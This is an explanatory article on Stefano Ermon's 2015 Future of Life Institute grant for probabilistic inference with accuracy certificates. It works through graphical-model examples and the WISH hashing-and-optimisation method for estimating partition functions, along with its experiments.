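# Robust probabilistic inference engines for autonomous agents: Stefano Ermon's 2015 project for the Future of Life Institute

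## The 2015 award and the computing problem behind it

Probabilistic inference means calculating how likely an event is, given a mathematical model of many uncertain things that influence one another. Medical diagnosis, computer vision and robotics all depend on it. For most models of realistic size, the exact calculation takes far too long, so engineers use approximations, most of which have no guaranteed limit on their error. Stefano Ermon, a computer scientist at Stanford University, addressed this problem in a research project titled "Robust probabilistic inference engines for autonomous agents". In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston-based organisation that supports research on the risks of advanced technology, recommended $250,000 for the project.

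### The award

The money came from the first round of a grant programme for AI safety. FLI held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico in January 2015, and Elon Musk afterwards announced a donation of $10 million for research. FLI then chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to award them about $7 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Funding would last up to three years, and most projects were to start by September 2015. Musk's donation could cover at most $6 million of the round. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that then went by the name Open Philanthropy Project, reviewed the applications, concluded that the cap would shut out promising proposals, and added $1,186,000. (FLI's later overview of the round, the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, puts the total at $6.5 million.)

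Ermon's proposal started from self-driving cars, which have to estimate such things as the probability that a pedestrian will cross or that another car will change lane. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Robust probabilistic inference engines for autonomous agents* (2023), he objected that existing reasoning software gives no worst-case guarantee on the quality of its results, so nobody can rule out a catastrophic failure. His technical abstract divided existing methods into exact ones, which are accurate but do not scale, and approximate ones, which scale better but usually carry no formal guarantee of accuracy. He promised technology that would both scale and guarantee accuracy. The guarantees would be "certificates" of accuracy, a term he took from formal verification, the practice of proving mathematically that a chip or a program meets its specification.

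FLI listed verification among the topics in its call for proposals. It also warned there that a good candidate for its money would generally not be a good candidate for the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main public funder of American computer science. Ermon's topic suited both funders, since the grants database Grantome lists a $90,000 NSF award to Stanford for September 2016 to August 2017 (number IIS-1649208). The award's abstract opens with almost the same sentence about self-driving cars and proposes inference algorithms with better theoretical guarantees. Open Philanthropy had thought it fairly likely that some of the 37 projects could have found money elsewhere, but did not consider this a major concern. It worried more that the research might not contribute usefully to AI safety, a risk it saw in the whole field at the time.

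### A model with three variables

A graphical model is a probability distribution over many variables in the form of a product of small factors, each of which involves only a few of the variables. A road scene with three yes-or-no variables is enough to show the calculations. P is 1 if a pedestrian steps off the kerb, B is 1 if the car ahead brakes, and S is 1 if a car in the next lane swerves across. Three factors, with made-up numbers, connect them:

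- a factor on P alone, equal to 4 if P = 0 and 1 if P = 1, because pedestrians mostly stay put;
- a factor on P and B, equal to 3 if they agree and 1 if they differ, because drivers brake for pedestrians;
- a factor on B and S, equal to 2 if they agree and 1 if they differ, because braking provokes swerving.

A configuration is an assignment of values to all the variables, and its weight is the product of the factors. Three binary variables have eight configurations.

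| P | B | S | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 | 0.400 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 × 3 × 1 = 12 | 0.200 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 × 1 × 1 = 4 | 0.067 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 × 1 × 2 = 8 | 0.133 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 × 1 × 2 = 2 | 0.033 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.017 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 × 3 × 1 = 3 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 × 3 × 2 = 6 | 0.100 |

The weights add up to 60. This total is the partition function, for which the usual letter is Z, and dividing a weight by Z turns it into a probability. Hsu, Achim and Ermon (2015), in *Tight Variational Bounds via Random Projections and I-Projections*, write the general form as

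p(x) = (1/Z) ∏ ψ(x), with Z = Σ ∏ ψ(x),

where x is a configuration, the ψ are the factors, the product runs over all factors and the sum over all configurations.

The marginal probability of an event is its probability with every other variable summed out. For the swerve, the four rows with S = 1 add up to 27, so its marginal probability is 27/60, or 0.45. Every marginal is a ratio of two sums like this one. If the car's camera has detected the pedestrian stepping out, only the last four rows matter, and the probability of a swerve rises to 7/12, about 0.58.

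A maximum a posteriori (MAP) query returns the single configuration with the greatest weight. Here that is the top row, in which nothing happens. A planner that looked only at that row would expect no swerve, although the chance of one is 45 percent. Weighing risks therefore usually requires the sums.

Model counting is the case in which every weight is 0 or 1, so Z is the number of configurations a logical formula allows. For example, four of the eight configurations obey the rule "if the pedestrian steps out, the car ahead brakes, and if the car ahead brakes, the other car swerves", so its model count is 4. This case matters because many inference and decision problems translate directly into counting, often with weights attached (Zhao, Chaturapruek and colleagues, 2015, *Closing the Gap Between Short and Long XORs for Model Counting*).

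### Why counting is harder than searching

Each further yes-or-no variable doubles the number of rows, so a model with n variables has 2^n rows. A model with 100 variables has about 1.3 × 10^30 rows, and a machine that added up a billion weights a second would need roughly forty trillion years to sum them all. A hundred variables is not many, since Hsu and colleagues tested their method on models of handwritten digits that had at least 884 variables.

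A MAP query ranges over the same 2^n rows and is also intractable in the worst case, but complexity theorists put the two problems in different classes. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. "Does any configuration satisfy this formula?" is in NP because a computer can quickly check whether a given configuration satisfies it. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the matching counting questions, such as "How many configurations satisfy this formula?" This problem, called model counting, is #P-complete, meaning that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for everything in #P.

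Counting solutions is at least as hard as searching for one, since the count also shows whether a solution exists. Counting with a search solver is difficult because the solver returns only one satisfying configuration per run. The naive method is to forbid each configuration once it is found and run the solver again until none remain. This takes one run per solution, and the number of solutions can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

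Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is easy. Suppose a depot has as many drivers as buses and a list of which driver can handle which bus. A laptop can quickly determine whether some assignment gives every driver a bus. The number of such assignments is the permanent of a table of zeros and ones, and Leslie Valiant showed in 1979 that computing it is #P-complete. Nobody has proved that #P problems must take longer than NP problems, but nearly everyone in the field believes they do. According to Xue, Ermon and colleagues (2016), in *Solving Marginal MAP Problems with NP Oracles and Parity Constraints*, MAP is NP-hard, marginal inference is #P-complete, and the mixture of the two that arises when an agent looks for the decision with the best average outcome is probably harder than either.

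Ermon's plan depended on approximate counting being much easier than exact counting. Theorists showed in the 1980s that a randomised algorithm can approximate any #P count in reasonable time if it can use an NP oracle, an idealised solver that always answers a search problem correctly. Hsu and colleagues add that the randomness seems to be essential. No such oracle exists, but engineers have spent decades developing good substitutes. SAT solvers search for configurations that satisfy a logical formula, and integer programming solvers search for the best configuration under linear constraints. Both can take exponential time in the worst case, but they solve many instances that arise in practice.

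### What the existing methods gave up

More than a year before the award, Ermon gave a talk at Microsoft Research in Cambridge titled *Decision Making and Inference under Limited Information and Large Dimensionality* (Ermon, 2014). He named the main families of inference methods as decomposition, variational methods and sampling. In the FLI abstract, the exact paradigm consists of decomposition, and the approximate paradigm consists of variational methods and sampling.

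Decomposition uses the factors to sum over one variable at a time. In the road scene, summing the last factor over S gives 2 + 1 = 3 for either value of B. Summing over P then gives 4 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 13 when B = 0 and 4 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 7 when B = 1. The total is 3 × 13 + 3 × 7 = 60, found without the table of eight rows. On a chain of a thousand variables, the same method needs work only in proportion to the length of the chain.

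This no longer holds when there are loops, because summing out a variable creates a new factor over all its remaining neighbours, and a factor on k yes-or-no variables needs a table of 2^k entries. On a square grid with n variables to a side, the tables grow to roughly 2^n entries. Hsu and colleagues ran the junction tree algorithm, a standard decomposition method, on grids up to 20 by 20 to get exact reference values. For larger grids they compared only upper and lower bounds.

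Variational methods replace the true distribution with the closest member of a simpler family. Mean field, the simplest of them, treats all variables as independent. For any such simpler distribution q, the inequality

log Z ≥ (entropy of q) + (average of log weight under q)

holds, so a mean field program adjusts q to make the right-hand side as large as possible and thereby obtains a lower bound on Z. For the road scene the best independent q gives Z ≥ 52.7, where the truth is 60. It also puts the pedestrian's chance of stepping out at 0.14, where the truth is 0.20. The bound is valid, but nothing in the calculation reveals the size of the gap. With three weakly connected variables the gap is small. On large grids with strong random interactions, Hsu and colleagues found mean field hundreds of orders of magnitude below another valid lower bound. A further difficulty is that the best q is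 itself hard to find, because the optimisation can get stuck at a local peak.

Sampling estimates a probability from examples. The usual technique, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), is a random walk among configurations. The probabilities of its moves are chosen so that, in the long run, it visits each configuration in proportion to its weight. These probabilities depend only on ratios of weights, so there is no need to compute Z. The fraction of time the walk spends at configurations with S = 1 estimates the chance of a swerve.

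The problem is how long the walk has to run. If the heavy configurations form two clusters with only light ones between them, the walk can stay inside one cluster for an exponentially long time, and nothing in its output will show that the other exists. Theorists have proved that the walk settles quickly for some families of models, which is presumably why Ermon wrote "in most cases" in his abstract. In general, according to Hsu and colleagues, obtaining representative samples is no easier than the original problem. Sampling can also miss rare events. If a dangerous event has a probability of one in a million, 10,000 perfect, independent samples will contain no instance of it 99 times out of 100.

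### What a certificate is

A certificate is evidence that accompanies an answer and lets someone else check or bound its accuracy. Ermon took the idea from combinatorial solvers. In his slides for FLI, *Robust probabilistic inference engines for autonomous agents*, he puts "certificates of optimality" alongside theorem provers and SAT solvers, and says the project aims to use such techniques for the probabilistic tasks of machine learning.

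An integer programming solver, for example, can produce such a certificate. It maximises a linear expression over variables that must take whole-number values, under linear constraints. A MAP query can be written in this form once logarithms have turned the product of factors into a sum. As it runs, the solver tracks the value of the best configuration found so far and an upper bound on what any configuration could achieve. The bound comes from relaxing the problem, for instance by letting a yes-or-no variable take the value 0.4. When the value and the bound meet, the best configuration found so far is provably optimal.

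The road scene is small enough to do this by hand, though with a cruder bound than a real solver would use. Suppose a planner wants the most likely way for the swerve to happen, so S must be 1. Trying P = 0 and B = 0 gives a weight of 12. Taking every factor at its largest value gives an upper bound of 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. A solver that ran out of time here could still report that its answer was within a factor of two of the best.

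With more time, the solver splits the problem by the value of B. If B = 0, the last factor is 1, so no weight can exceed 4 × 3 × 1 = 12. If B = 1, only two configurations remain, with weights 8 and 6. These cases cover every configuration, so no weight exceeds 12. The list of cases and bounds is the certificate, and anyone can check it without knowing how the solver searched.

A sum has no obvious short proof of this sort. The certified MAP answer does put bounds on Z, which must be at least 24 (one row has that weight) and at most 8 × 24 = 192 (no row has more). For n variables, though, the upper bound is 2^n times the lower one, which is too loose to be useful for any model large enough to be of interest. The project mainly tried to shrink that ratio to a modest one, in some results a constant such as 16, by running search solvers on randomly chosen parts of the problem. Because the algorithm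 makes random choices, there is a small chance that the resulting guarantee does not hold. A solver's proof of optimality carries no such chance, so the word "certificate" in the FLI abstract covers guarantees of unequal strength.

Another project in the same round used the word differently. It planned to write formal specifications for standard inference algorithms, including mean field and a form of MCMC, and to prove that the team's code meets them (Future of Life Institute, 2023). Such a proof rules out programming errors but does not make the algorithm more accurate, so a correct mean field program would still return 52.7 for the road scene. Ermon's certificates are also limited, because they cover the calculation and assume that the model is right. His slides list precise models and accurate reasoning as separate requirements for safety. If the factor of 4 for cautious pedestrians is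 wrong, the real chance of a swerve may differ from 0.45, even with a proof that the model gives that number.

### The papers

The Future of Life Institute's *How Self-Driving Cars Use Probability*, an article on the project, credits four papers to it, all from conferences in 2016. Ermon's slides add one more. The five are:

- Zhao and colleagues, on how many variables a parity constraint needs (a parity constraint is a condition that the sum of chosen binary variables be even or odd);
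- Hsu and colleagues, on giving variational methods a guarantee;
- a paper by Tudor Achim and colleagues on hash functions, the random rules that divide up the configurations, beyond the parity kind;
- a paper by Kim and colleagues on drawing exact samples with an integer programming solver, which FLI's article connects with the solver's "proof certificates";
- Xue and colleagues, on choosing the best decision when the outcomes are uncertain.

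The item labeled "Satisfiability Modulo Theory solvers for statistical hypothesis testing" in the slides appears to be the paper by Zhao and colleagues. They apply their bounds to counting tables of data, a problem that comes up in a statistical test called Fisher's exact test. They do the counting with an SMT solver, a SAT solver that also handles arithmetic. The slides also list a paper by "Achim et al." at the AISTATS conference, which must be the one by Hsu and colleagues, on which Achim was an equal first contributor. FLI's one-line description of the Zhao paper is slightly inaccurate because it credits the paper with results on low-density parity check codes, a family of error-correcting codes, but Zhao and colleagues leave those codes to future research.

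Zhao and colleagues acknowledge FLI grant 2015-143902. The award seems to have sped up work already under way, since Hsu and colleagues posted their preprint in October 2015 and Zhao and colleagues posted theirs in December, when most projects in the programme had only just begun. For the second year, the team planned to look for worst-case guarantees in decision-making under uncertainty, and the late 2016 paper by Xue and colleagues fits that plan. Four of the five papers, all but the one on exact sampling, build on a method that Ermon and three co-authors published in 2013.

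## WISH: estimating a sum by hashing and optimization

*Taming the Curse of Dimensionality* (Ermon, Gomes and colleagues, 2013) introduced WISH, short for Weighted-Integrals-And-Sums-By-Hashing. The paper presents it as a way to estimate partition functions, but it works for any sum of non-negative weights over 2^n configurations. WISH calls a solver many times to find the heaviest configuration, each time under a different set of random parity constraints, and estimates the sum from the answers without adding up all the weights. If the solver answers every query correctly, the estimate is very probably within a factor of 16 of the true sum.

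### Cutting a set in half

Larry Stockmeyer used hashing to estimate counts with an NP oracle in 1983, thirty years before WISH. According to *Approximate Model Counting*, a handbook chapter by Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi, his method was impractical because it needed far too many oracle calls on formulas that were far too large. In 1986, Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani used random parity constraints to study whether satisfiability becomes easier when a formula has at most one solution, and they gave evidence that it does not.

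Gomes, Sabharwal and Selman (2006), in *Model Counting*, turned these constraints into a practical counter, MBound. Each random parity constraint removes about half of a formula's solutions, wherever they lie. If the formula still has a solution after s constraints, it probably started with something like 2^s solutions or more. One test was to count the ways of colouring the lines between 23 points red or blue so that no four points are joined only by red lines and no five only by blue lines. With 65 random constraints added, an ordinary SAT solver still found a colouring in each of seven trials. To be safe, they halved the implied figure and reported at least 2^64 colourings, about 1.8 × 10^19, with 99 percent confidence. This took less than two hours, while an exact counter had found 194,127 colourings after twelve hours.

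The same three authors used the constraints to draw solutions almost uniformly at random, in work that Gomes, Sabharwal and Selman (2006), in *Near-Uniform Sampling of Combinatorial Spaces Using XOR Constraints*, describe. MBound had two limitations. It could only count, so every weight had to be 0 or 1, and the user had to guess a suitable number of constraints. WISH, which the three wrote with Ermon, removed both. (In the same year Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi independently published ApproxMC, a counter for the unweighted case.)

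### Slicing the sum by rank

Suppose a model has three binary variables, and its eight configurations have the weights 8, 5, 4, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1, listed from heaviest to lightest. They add up to 24. WISH needs only the weights at ranks 1, 2, 4 and 8. In general, b_i is the weight of the configuration at rank 2^i, so here

b_0 = 8, b_1 = 5, b_2 = 2, b_3 = 1.

These ranks divide the list into groups. After the heaviest configuration come groups of one (rank 2), two (ranks 3 and 4) and four (ranks 5 to 8), and in a larger model the groups go on doubling. The group that ends at rank 2^(i+1) has 2^i members. None of them weighs more than b_i or less than b_(i+1), because the list is in order. Giving every member the smallest possible weight yields a lower sum, and giving every member the largest yields an upper sum:

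L = b_0 + Σ 2^i b_(i+1)

U = b_0 + Σ 2^i b_i

where i runs from 0 to n − 1. In the example, L = 8 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 4×1 = 21 and U = 8 + 1×8 + 2×5 + 4×2 = 34, with the true total of 24 between them.

The upper sum U is at most twice the lower sum L. Doubling L gives 2b_0 + Σ 2^(i+1) b_(i+1), which regroups to U + 2^n b_n, and 2^n b_n cannot be negative. In the example, 2L = 42, U = 34 and 2^n b_n = 8. So L is within a factor of 2 of the total, however unevenly the weights are spread.

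For a model with 100 variables, 101 numbers determine a sum of 2^100 terms to within a factor of 2. Ermon and his co-authors also considered slicing by weight, which would mean estimating how many configurations exceed each of a series of weight thresholds. The number of slices would grow with the ratio between the heaviest and lightest weights, which can be enormous. Slicing by rank always takes n + 1 numbers for n variables, whatever the weights are.

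The first of these numbers, b_0, is the answer to an ordinary MAP query. The others are harder to obtain because a solver can find the heaviest configuration but cannot directly find, for example, the one at rank 2^50. Listing all the heavier ones would take 2^50 runs.

### Thinning with parity constraints

WISH estimates b_i by discarding configurations at random until about one in 2^i remains, then finding the heaviest survivor. If one configuration in four survives, the heaviest survivor typically ranks around fourth among all configurations. Making a separate random choice for each of the 2^n configurations would take too long, so WISH uses parity constraints to discard them.

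The table assigns the eight weights to the configurations of three variables, in an arbitrary arrangement, and shows the parity of two sums.

| x1 x2 x3 | Weight | x1 + x2 | x1 + x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 1 | 8 | even | odd |
| 1 0 0 | 5 | odd | odd |
| 0 1 1 | 4 | odd | odd |
| 0 0 0 | 2 | even | even |
| 1 1 0 | 2 | even | odd |
| 0 1 0 | 1 | odd | even |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | odd | even |
| 1 1 1 | 1 | even | even |

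If x1 + x2 must be odd, the configurations with weights 5, 4, 1 and 1 remain, and the solver returns 5, which happens to equal b_1. If x1 + x2 must be even, the solver returns 8. Requiring x1 + x3 to be even is unlucky because it removes the three heaviest configurations, and the solver returns 2.

To draw a constraint, WISH tosses a coin for each variable to decide whether to include it in the sum, and one more to decide whether the sum must be even or odd. With three variables there are 16 equally likely outcomes. The largest weight among the assignments that satisfy the constraint is 8 in eight outcomes, 5 in four, 4 in two and 2 in one. In the remaining outcome, the constraint includes no variables but requires an odd sum, so no assignment satisfies it and the result counts as 0.

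For i constraints at once, the usual notation is Ax = b mod 2. Here A is a random table of zeros and ones with i rows and n columns, x is the configuration, and b is a list of i random parities. (This b has nothing to do with the weights b_i.) The whole algorithm is then short:

1. For each level i from 0 to n, draw i random parity constraints and have the solver find the heaviest configuration that satisfies them all.
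2. Repeat this T times with fresh constraints and take the median answer, M_i. (Level 0 has no constraints, so M_0 = b_0.)
3. Return M_0 + Σ 2^i M_(i+1), which is the lower sum with the medians in place of the true weights.

On the example, with a large odd number of repetitions, M_0 is 8. M_1 is 8 or 5 with equal chance, because the heaviest configuration survives a single constraint exactly half the time. M_2 settles at 4 and M_3 at 1. The estimate is 28 or 25, and the true total is 24. M_2 is twice b_2, which raises the estimate, but the lower sum was too small, so the two errors partly cancel.

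### Why independence between pairs is enough

A random constraint keeps any given configuration with probability 1/2, because the last coin toss decides which parity the constraint requires. So i constraints keep it with probability 1/2^i. Together, the i constraints form a hash function that sorts the configurations into 2^i cells, one for each pattern of parities, and the solver searches one cell.

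This uniformity is not sufficient, because a rule that kept either everything or nothing could also be uniform, and it would reveal nothing about ranks. WISH also needs pairwise independence, meaning that the survival of one configuration carries no information about the survival of any other one. A constraint separates two different configurations exactly when it includes an odd number of the variables on which they differ. They differ on at least one variable, and the coin toss for that variable decides whether the number is odd or even. The constraint therefore separates them with probability exactly 1/2, which makes their survival independent.

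Larger groups can be dependent. In the table, any constraint that keeps 001, 100 and 011 must also keep 110, because 110 is their bitwise sum modulo 2. A hash function with complete independence would need a separate random entry for each of the 2^n configurations, so no computer could store it for large n. The i parity constraints need only i(n + 1) random bits.

Dependence within larger groups does not matter because the proof uses only the mean and variance of the number of survivors, and the variance of a sum depends only on pairs. Of the 2^(i+2) heaviest configurations, four times the 2^i that the level targets, an average of four survive i constraints, with a variance below four. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity is far from its mean, the chance that none survives is at most 4/4² = 1/4. So with probability at least 3/4 the solver's answer is at least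 b_(i+2).

An even simpler argument works in the other direction. Of the 2^(i−2) heaviest configurations, an average of a quarter of one survives, so the chance that any survives is at most 1/4. With probability at least 3/4, then, the answer is no more than b_(i−2). The median of T answers can be too high only if at least half of them are too high, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially as T grows. The same holds for answers that are too low. (The published proof of the lower side has 5/9 instead of 3/4, which also works because it exceeds one half.)

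The medians may still be far from the true b_i in value. If the weight drops from a million to 1 near rank 2^i, M_i can be wrong by a factor of a million. But the argument limits the error in rank to a factor of 4 in either direction. Each value's multiplier in the final sum is therefore also off by at most a factor of 4, which keeps the sum accurate to within a constant factor.

### The factor of 16 and the number of queries

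With high probability, every M_i lies between b_(i+2) and b_(i−2). Replacing each b_i in the lower sum with b_(i+2) gives a low end, and replacing it with b_(i−2) gives a high end. An index below 0 is set to 0, and one above n is set to n. The true sum and the estimate both lie between these two ends. The ends are four levels apart, and each shift of one level changes the sum by at most a factor of 2, so the high end is at most 2^4 = 16 times the low end. In the example the ends are 15 and 52, a ratio of about 3.5.

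For any failure probability delta, WISH provably makes on the order of n ln n ln(1/delta) MAP queries and, with probability at least 1 − delta, returns an estimate within a factor of 16 of the true sum. The probability is only over the algorithm's own coin tosses. The guarantee holds for every weight function, including one designed by an adversary who cannot see the coin tosses in advance.

For 100 variables and a delta of 0.01, the paper's formula gives about 5,050 repetitions per level, or half a million queries. The formula's constants are larger than necessary. Using the figure of 3/4 on both sides and adding up the chances of failure over all levels shows that 80 repetitions per level, or 8,000 queries, are enough. The queries do not depend on one another, so a cluster can run them in parallel.

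Ding, Wang and colleagues later reduced the number of queries in *Towards Efficient Discrete Integration via Adaptive Quantile Queries* (2019). If b_10 and b_20 are nearly equal, so are all the values between them, and those levels don't need to be queried. Their algorithm, AdaWISH, therefore starts with the two ends of the range and splits it only where the weights change noticeably. It still guarantees an estimate within a constant factor. AdaWISH saved 47 to 60 percent of the queries on Ising models (described below) and a median of 81.5 percent on problems from an inference competition. Such savings aren't always possible, since Ding and colleagues also proved that any algorithm with a constant-factor guarantee for all weight functions needs a number of queries at least proportional to n for some of them.

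Fewer queries help only if the solver can answer each one, and the theorem assumes that the solver always finds the optimum. ToulBar2, the solver Ermon and his co-authors used for most of their experiments, produces a certificate of optimality when it finishes. Someone verifying a WISH estimate could check every certificate but would still have to trust that the constraints came from fair coin tosses.

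### Buying accuracy with copies

An error of a factor of 16 is too large for most uses of probability. A marginal probability is a ratio of two sums, so if each sum can be off by a factor of 16, the ratio can be off by a factor of 256. In the road scene, a swerve with a true probability of 0.45 could be estimated at 0.002.

Chakraborty and colleagues credit Stockmeyer with a general way to reduce the error. The method uses k copies of the model with separate variables, and defines the weight of a joint configuration as the product of the weights in the copies. The sum over all joint configurations is then W^k, where W is the original sum. Running WISH on the joint model and taking the k-th root of the result reduces the error from a factor of 16 to a factor of 16^(1/k).

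For the example with a total of 24, two copies have a total of 24² = 576. An estimate within a factor of 16 of 576 lies between 36 and 9,216, so its square root lies between 6 and 96, within a factor of 4 of 24. The table shows how the method scales for a model that starts with 100 variables.

| Copies | Guaranteed factor | Variables | Average variables per constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 100 | 50 |
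| 2 | 4 | 200 | 100 |
| 4 | 2 | 400 | 200 |
| 10 | 1.32 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 30 | 1.10 | 3,000 | 1,500 |

The number of queries grows only slightly faster than the number of copies, k. But each query is now a search over k times as many variables, under constraints k times as long, and a search solver's running time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Ermon and colleagues acknowledge that the extra variables might increase the running time significantly. Reaching an accuracy of 10 percent on a model of 100 variables would require optimal answers to MAP queries with 3,000 variables, so in practice the factor of 16 is hard to improve this way.

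### When the solver runs out of time

Solvers often reach a time limit after finding a good configuration but before proving that it is the best. WISH can still use these configurations, but it then guarantees only a lower bound on the true sum. Each configuration satisfies the constraints, so its weight is at most the optimum. The medians, and therefore the output, are at most what full optimisation would have given. So with probability at least 1 − delta, the true sum is at least 1/16 of the output.

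The upper bound on the true sum is lost. The solver may have missed a much heavier configuration, so the true sum may be any number of times larger than the output. If every answer is known to be within a factor of L of the optimum, the output is still within a factor of 16L of the true sum, but a solver that only searches for good configurations does not provide L. Ding and colleagues say that estimates from unfinished queries have no guarantee, which is true of a two-sided guarantee but overlooks the lower bound.

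WISH's lower bound on Z never gets worse with more computing time, and it is within a constant factor of the true value once all queries are finished. This makes WISH an anytime algorithm, which a user can stop at any point and still have a valid bound. For safety, though, a lower bound may be less useful than an upper bound, because a lower bound on the sum over dangerous outcomes can justify braking but not driving on.

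### Upper bounds from relaxed problems

A second paper from the same year, *Optimization With Parity Constraints* (Ermon, Gomes and colleagues, 2013), recovers an upper bound on the sum by applying the argument about unfinished queries in reverse. If a method provides an upper bound on the optimum of each query, then running WISH on those bounds gives an output that is at least 1/16 of the true sum, with probability at least 1 − delta. Multiplying the output by 16 therefore gives the upper bound.

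Integer programming solvers track an upper bound alongside the value of the best configuration found so far. If the solver runs out of time, a single run of WISH can use these two numbers from each query to compute a lower and an upper bound on Z. The upper bound takes polynomial time to compute if the solver uses only the first relaxation, in which variables may take fractional values, but then there is no limit on how loose it can be.

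Parity constraints are difficult to express as linear inequalities. One encoding adds an inequality for every assignment with the wrong parity, which takes 2^(k−1) inequalities for a constraint on k variables. This is manageable for ten variables (512 inequalities) but impossible for fifty. A more compact encoding, by Mihalis Yannakakis, adds extra variables instead, and the total size for all the constraints grows as n³. The authors used the first encoding for constraints of up to ten variables and the compact one for longer constraints. Relaxation also weakens the constraints badly, because setting every variable to one half satisfies all the inequalities for any parity constraint on two or more variables. The solver therefore has to do a lot of splitting before the constraints have much effect.

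The same set of parity constraints can be written in many ways, and the choice affects how well the solver performs. Replacing a constraint with the sum of itself and another constraint does not change which configurations survive. Ermon and colleagues used Gauss-Jordan elimination, the standard procedure for solving linear equations, to rewrite the constraints so that each involves fewer variables. They tested this on a grid of 100 variables, giving CPLEX, a commercial integer programming solver, ten minutes per query. Without the rewriting, CPLEX found no valid configuration once there were more than 15 constraints. With it, both bounds improved markedly, especially at the levels with many constraints. A further round of rewriting, which looked for short sums of up to four constraints, slightly improved the upper bound but made the lower bound much worse, so they dropped it.

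They also reduced the number of random bits the method needs. They tossed coins only for the first row and first column of the table A and copied each value down its diagonal, rather than tossing a coin for every entry. For 50 constraints on 100 variables, this takes 149 random bits instead of 5,000. The resulting hash functions are still pairwise independent, so the theorem holds unchanged, and the algorithm is more stable from run to run.

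Ermon and colleagues also showed that parity constraints can make an easy search hard. WISH gives a fast approximate count if a fast algorithm can approximate its constrained searches, but being able to find the best unconstrained configuration quickly, as in assigning drivers to buses, does not guarantee this. They considered a model whose variables do not interact, so the unconstrained MAP query is trivial. With parity constraints, finding the heaviest configuration is the same as decoding a message sent over a noisy channel, where the receiver looks for the smallest set of flipped bits that explains the parity errors. Coding theorists had already shown that this is NP-hard, even to approximate within any constant factor. Practical decoders still do well because they use codes whose parity constraints involve only a few variables each, whereas those in WISH involve half of all variables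 on average.

### The experiments

Both 2013 papers tested WISH on Ising models, which come from the physics of magnets. Each variable is a spin with two possible values, and each factor makes a pair of spins more likely to agree or more likely to differ. The papers compared WISH with mean field, which gives a lower bound on Z; tree-reweighted belief propagation, which gives an upper bound; and loopy belief propagation, which gives an estimate with no guarantee. All three are variational methods or closely related to them, and are much faster than WISH.

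The first experiment used models of 10 to 60 spins in which every spin interacts with every other. Decomposition doesn't help with such dense models, and brute force was feasible only up to about 25 spins. Ermon and colleagues ran WISH on a cluster of 642 processor cores with a limit of eight hours per query, and the solver proved optimality for every query. Up to 25 spins, WISH's estimates were indistinguishable from the exact values on the plot, while the other methods began to diverge at about that size. Beyond 25 spins there were no exact values, but the competing estimates fell well outside the interval that the theorem gives for WISH.

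The authors knew of no other practical method with such guarantees for sums over 2^60 items. WISH used considerable computing power, however. Adding up 2^60 weights by brute force, at a billion per second, would take one core about 36 years or 642 cores about three weeks. WISH was clearly better than brute force at this size, but the largest model with a full guarantee had only 60 variables.

The second experiment used 10 by 10 grids, for which the junction tree method gives exact values. Each query was limited to 15 minutes and many did not finish, so only the lower bound applied. WISH was still accurate over a wide range of interaction strengths and often beat all three competitors. It did slightly worse at strengths around 1, where the levels with about n/2 = 50 constraints contribute most to the sum. Queries at these levels tend to be the hardest to solve, because with few constraints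 the problem is close to the original MAP query, and with nearly n constraints hardly any configurations are left to search. If these queries do not finish, the estimate can be too low.

In their second paper, Ermon and colleagues repeated the test on 10 by 10 and 15 by 15 grids, using CPLEX and allowing ten minutes per query. The lower bounds were nearly exact. The upper bounds were looser, but for strong interactions they were much tighter than those of tree-reweighted belief propagation, which does badly there. Neither the original WISH nor the sampling methods of the time could provide an upper bound when queries were unfinished.

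The third experiment estimated the number of completed Sudoku grids, which is 6.671 × 10^21. Other researchers had found that number by exploiting the puzzle's symmetries. The only symmetry WISH used was to fix the first 3 by 3 block, which divides the count by 9! = 362,880. Because the weights are all 0 or 1, the authors replaced the MAP solver with CryptoMiniSAT, a SAT solver from cryptography that handles parity constraints directly. It found a valid grid 60 percent of the time with 52 random constraints and 45 percent of the time with 53, so the median answer is 1 up to level 52. The estimate is therefore 2^52 × 9!, or about 1.634 × 10^21, which is about a quarter of the true count.

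Queries at higher levels timed out, so this is an estimate from below. The formal lower bound is 16 times smaller, about 10^20. Mean field and belief propagation failed on the same problem. The authors softened the rules for them, so that breaking one incurred a penalty instead of ruling the grid out, but the totals were still e^(−238) and e^(−119), far below one grid. Both methods rely on local calculations, while the rules of Sudoku tie distant cells together.

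The last experiment compared three models of handwritten digits. All were restricted Boltzmann machines, simple neural networks with one layer of visible units (here 196) and one of hidden units (here 50). They differed only in whether training used 1, 10 or 15 sampling steps. Determining which model fits the data best requires Z for each. With a limit of ten minutes per query, WISH gave average log-likelihoods of −41.70, −40.35 and −40.01, respectively, ranking the 15-step model first. Mean field gave −35.47, −36.08 and −36.84, the reverse order.

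Images drawn from the three models support WISH's ranking, as does the expectation that more sampling steps improve training. However, the guarantee allows Z to be off by a factor of 16, or 2.77 in log-likelihood, while the WISH scores differ by only 1.35 between the first two models and 0.34 between the last two. Errors within the guaranteed range could have reversed the ranking even if the solver had finished every query, which it did not. There was also no exact value to compare with.

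In these tests, WISH was usually much more accurate than the theorem requires, and the time per query was the main limit on its use. Chakraborty and colleagues write that weighted counting has been slower to scale than plain counting partly because it lacks efficient MAP solvers that can handle parity constraints, while plain counting has good SAT solvers that can. Shorter constraints are easier for any solver, and the second 2013 paper proves that the lower bound still holds when each constraint involves only a few variables. The proof of the upper bound relies on pairwise independence, which short constraints do not have.

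## Short parity constraints: how few variables suffice

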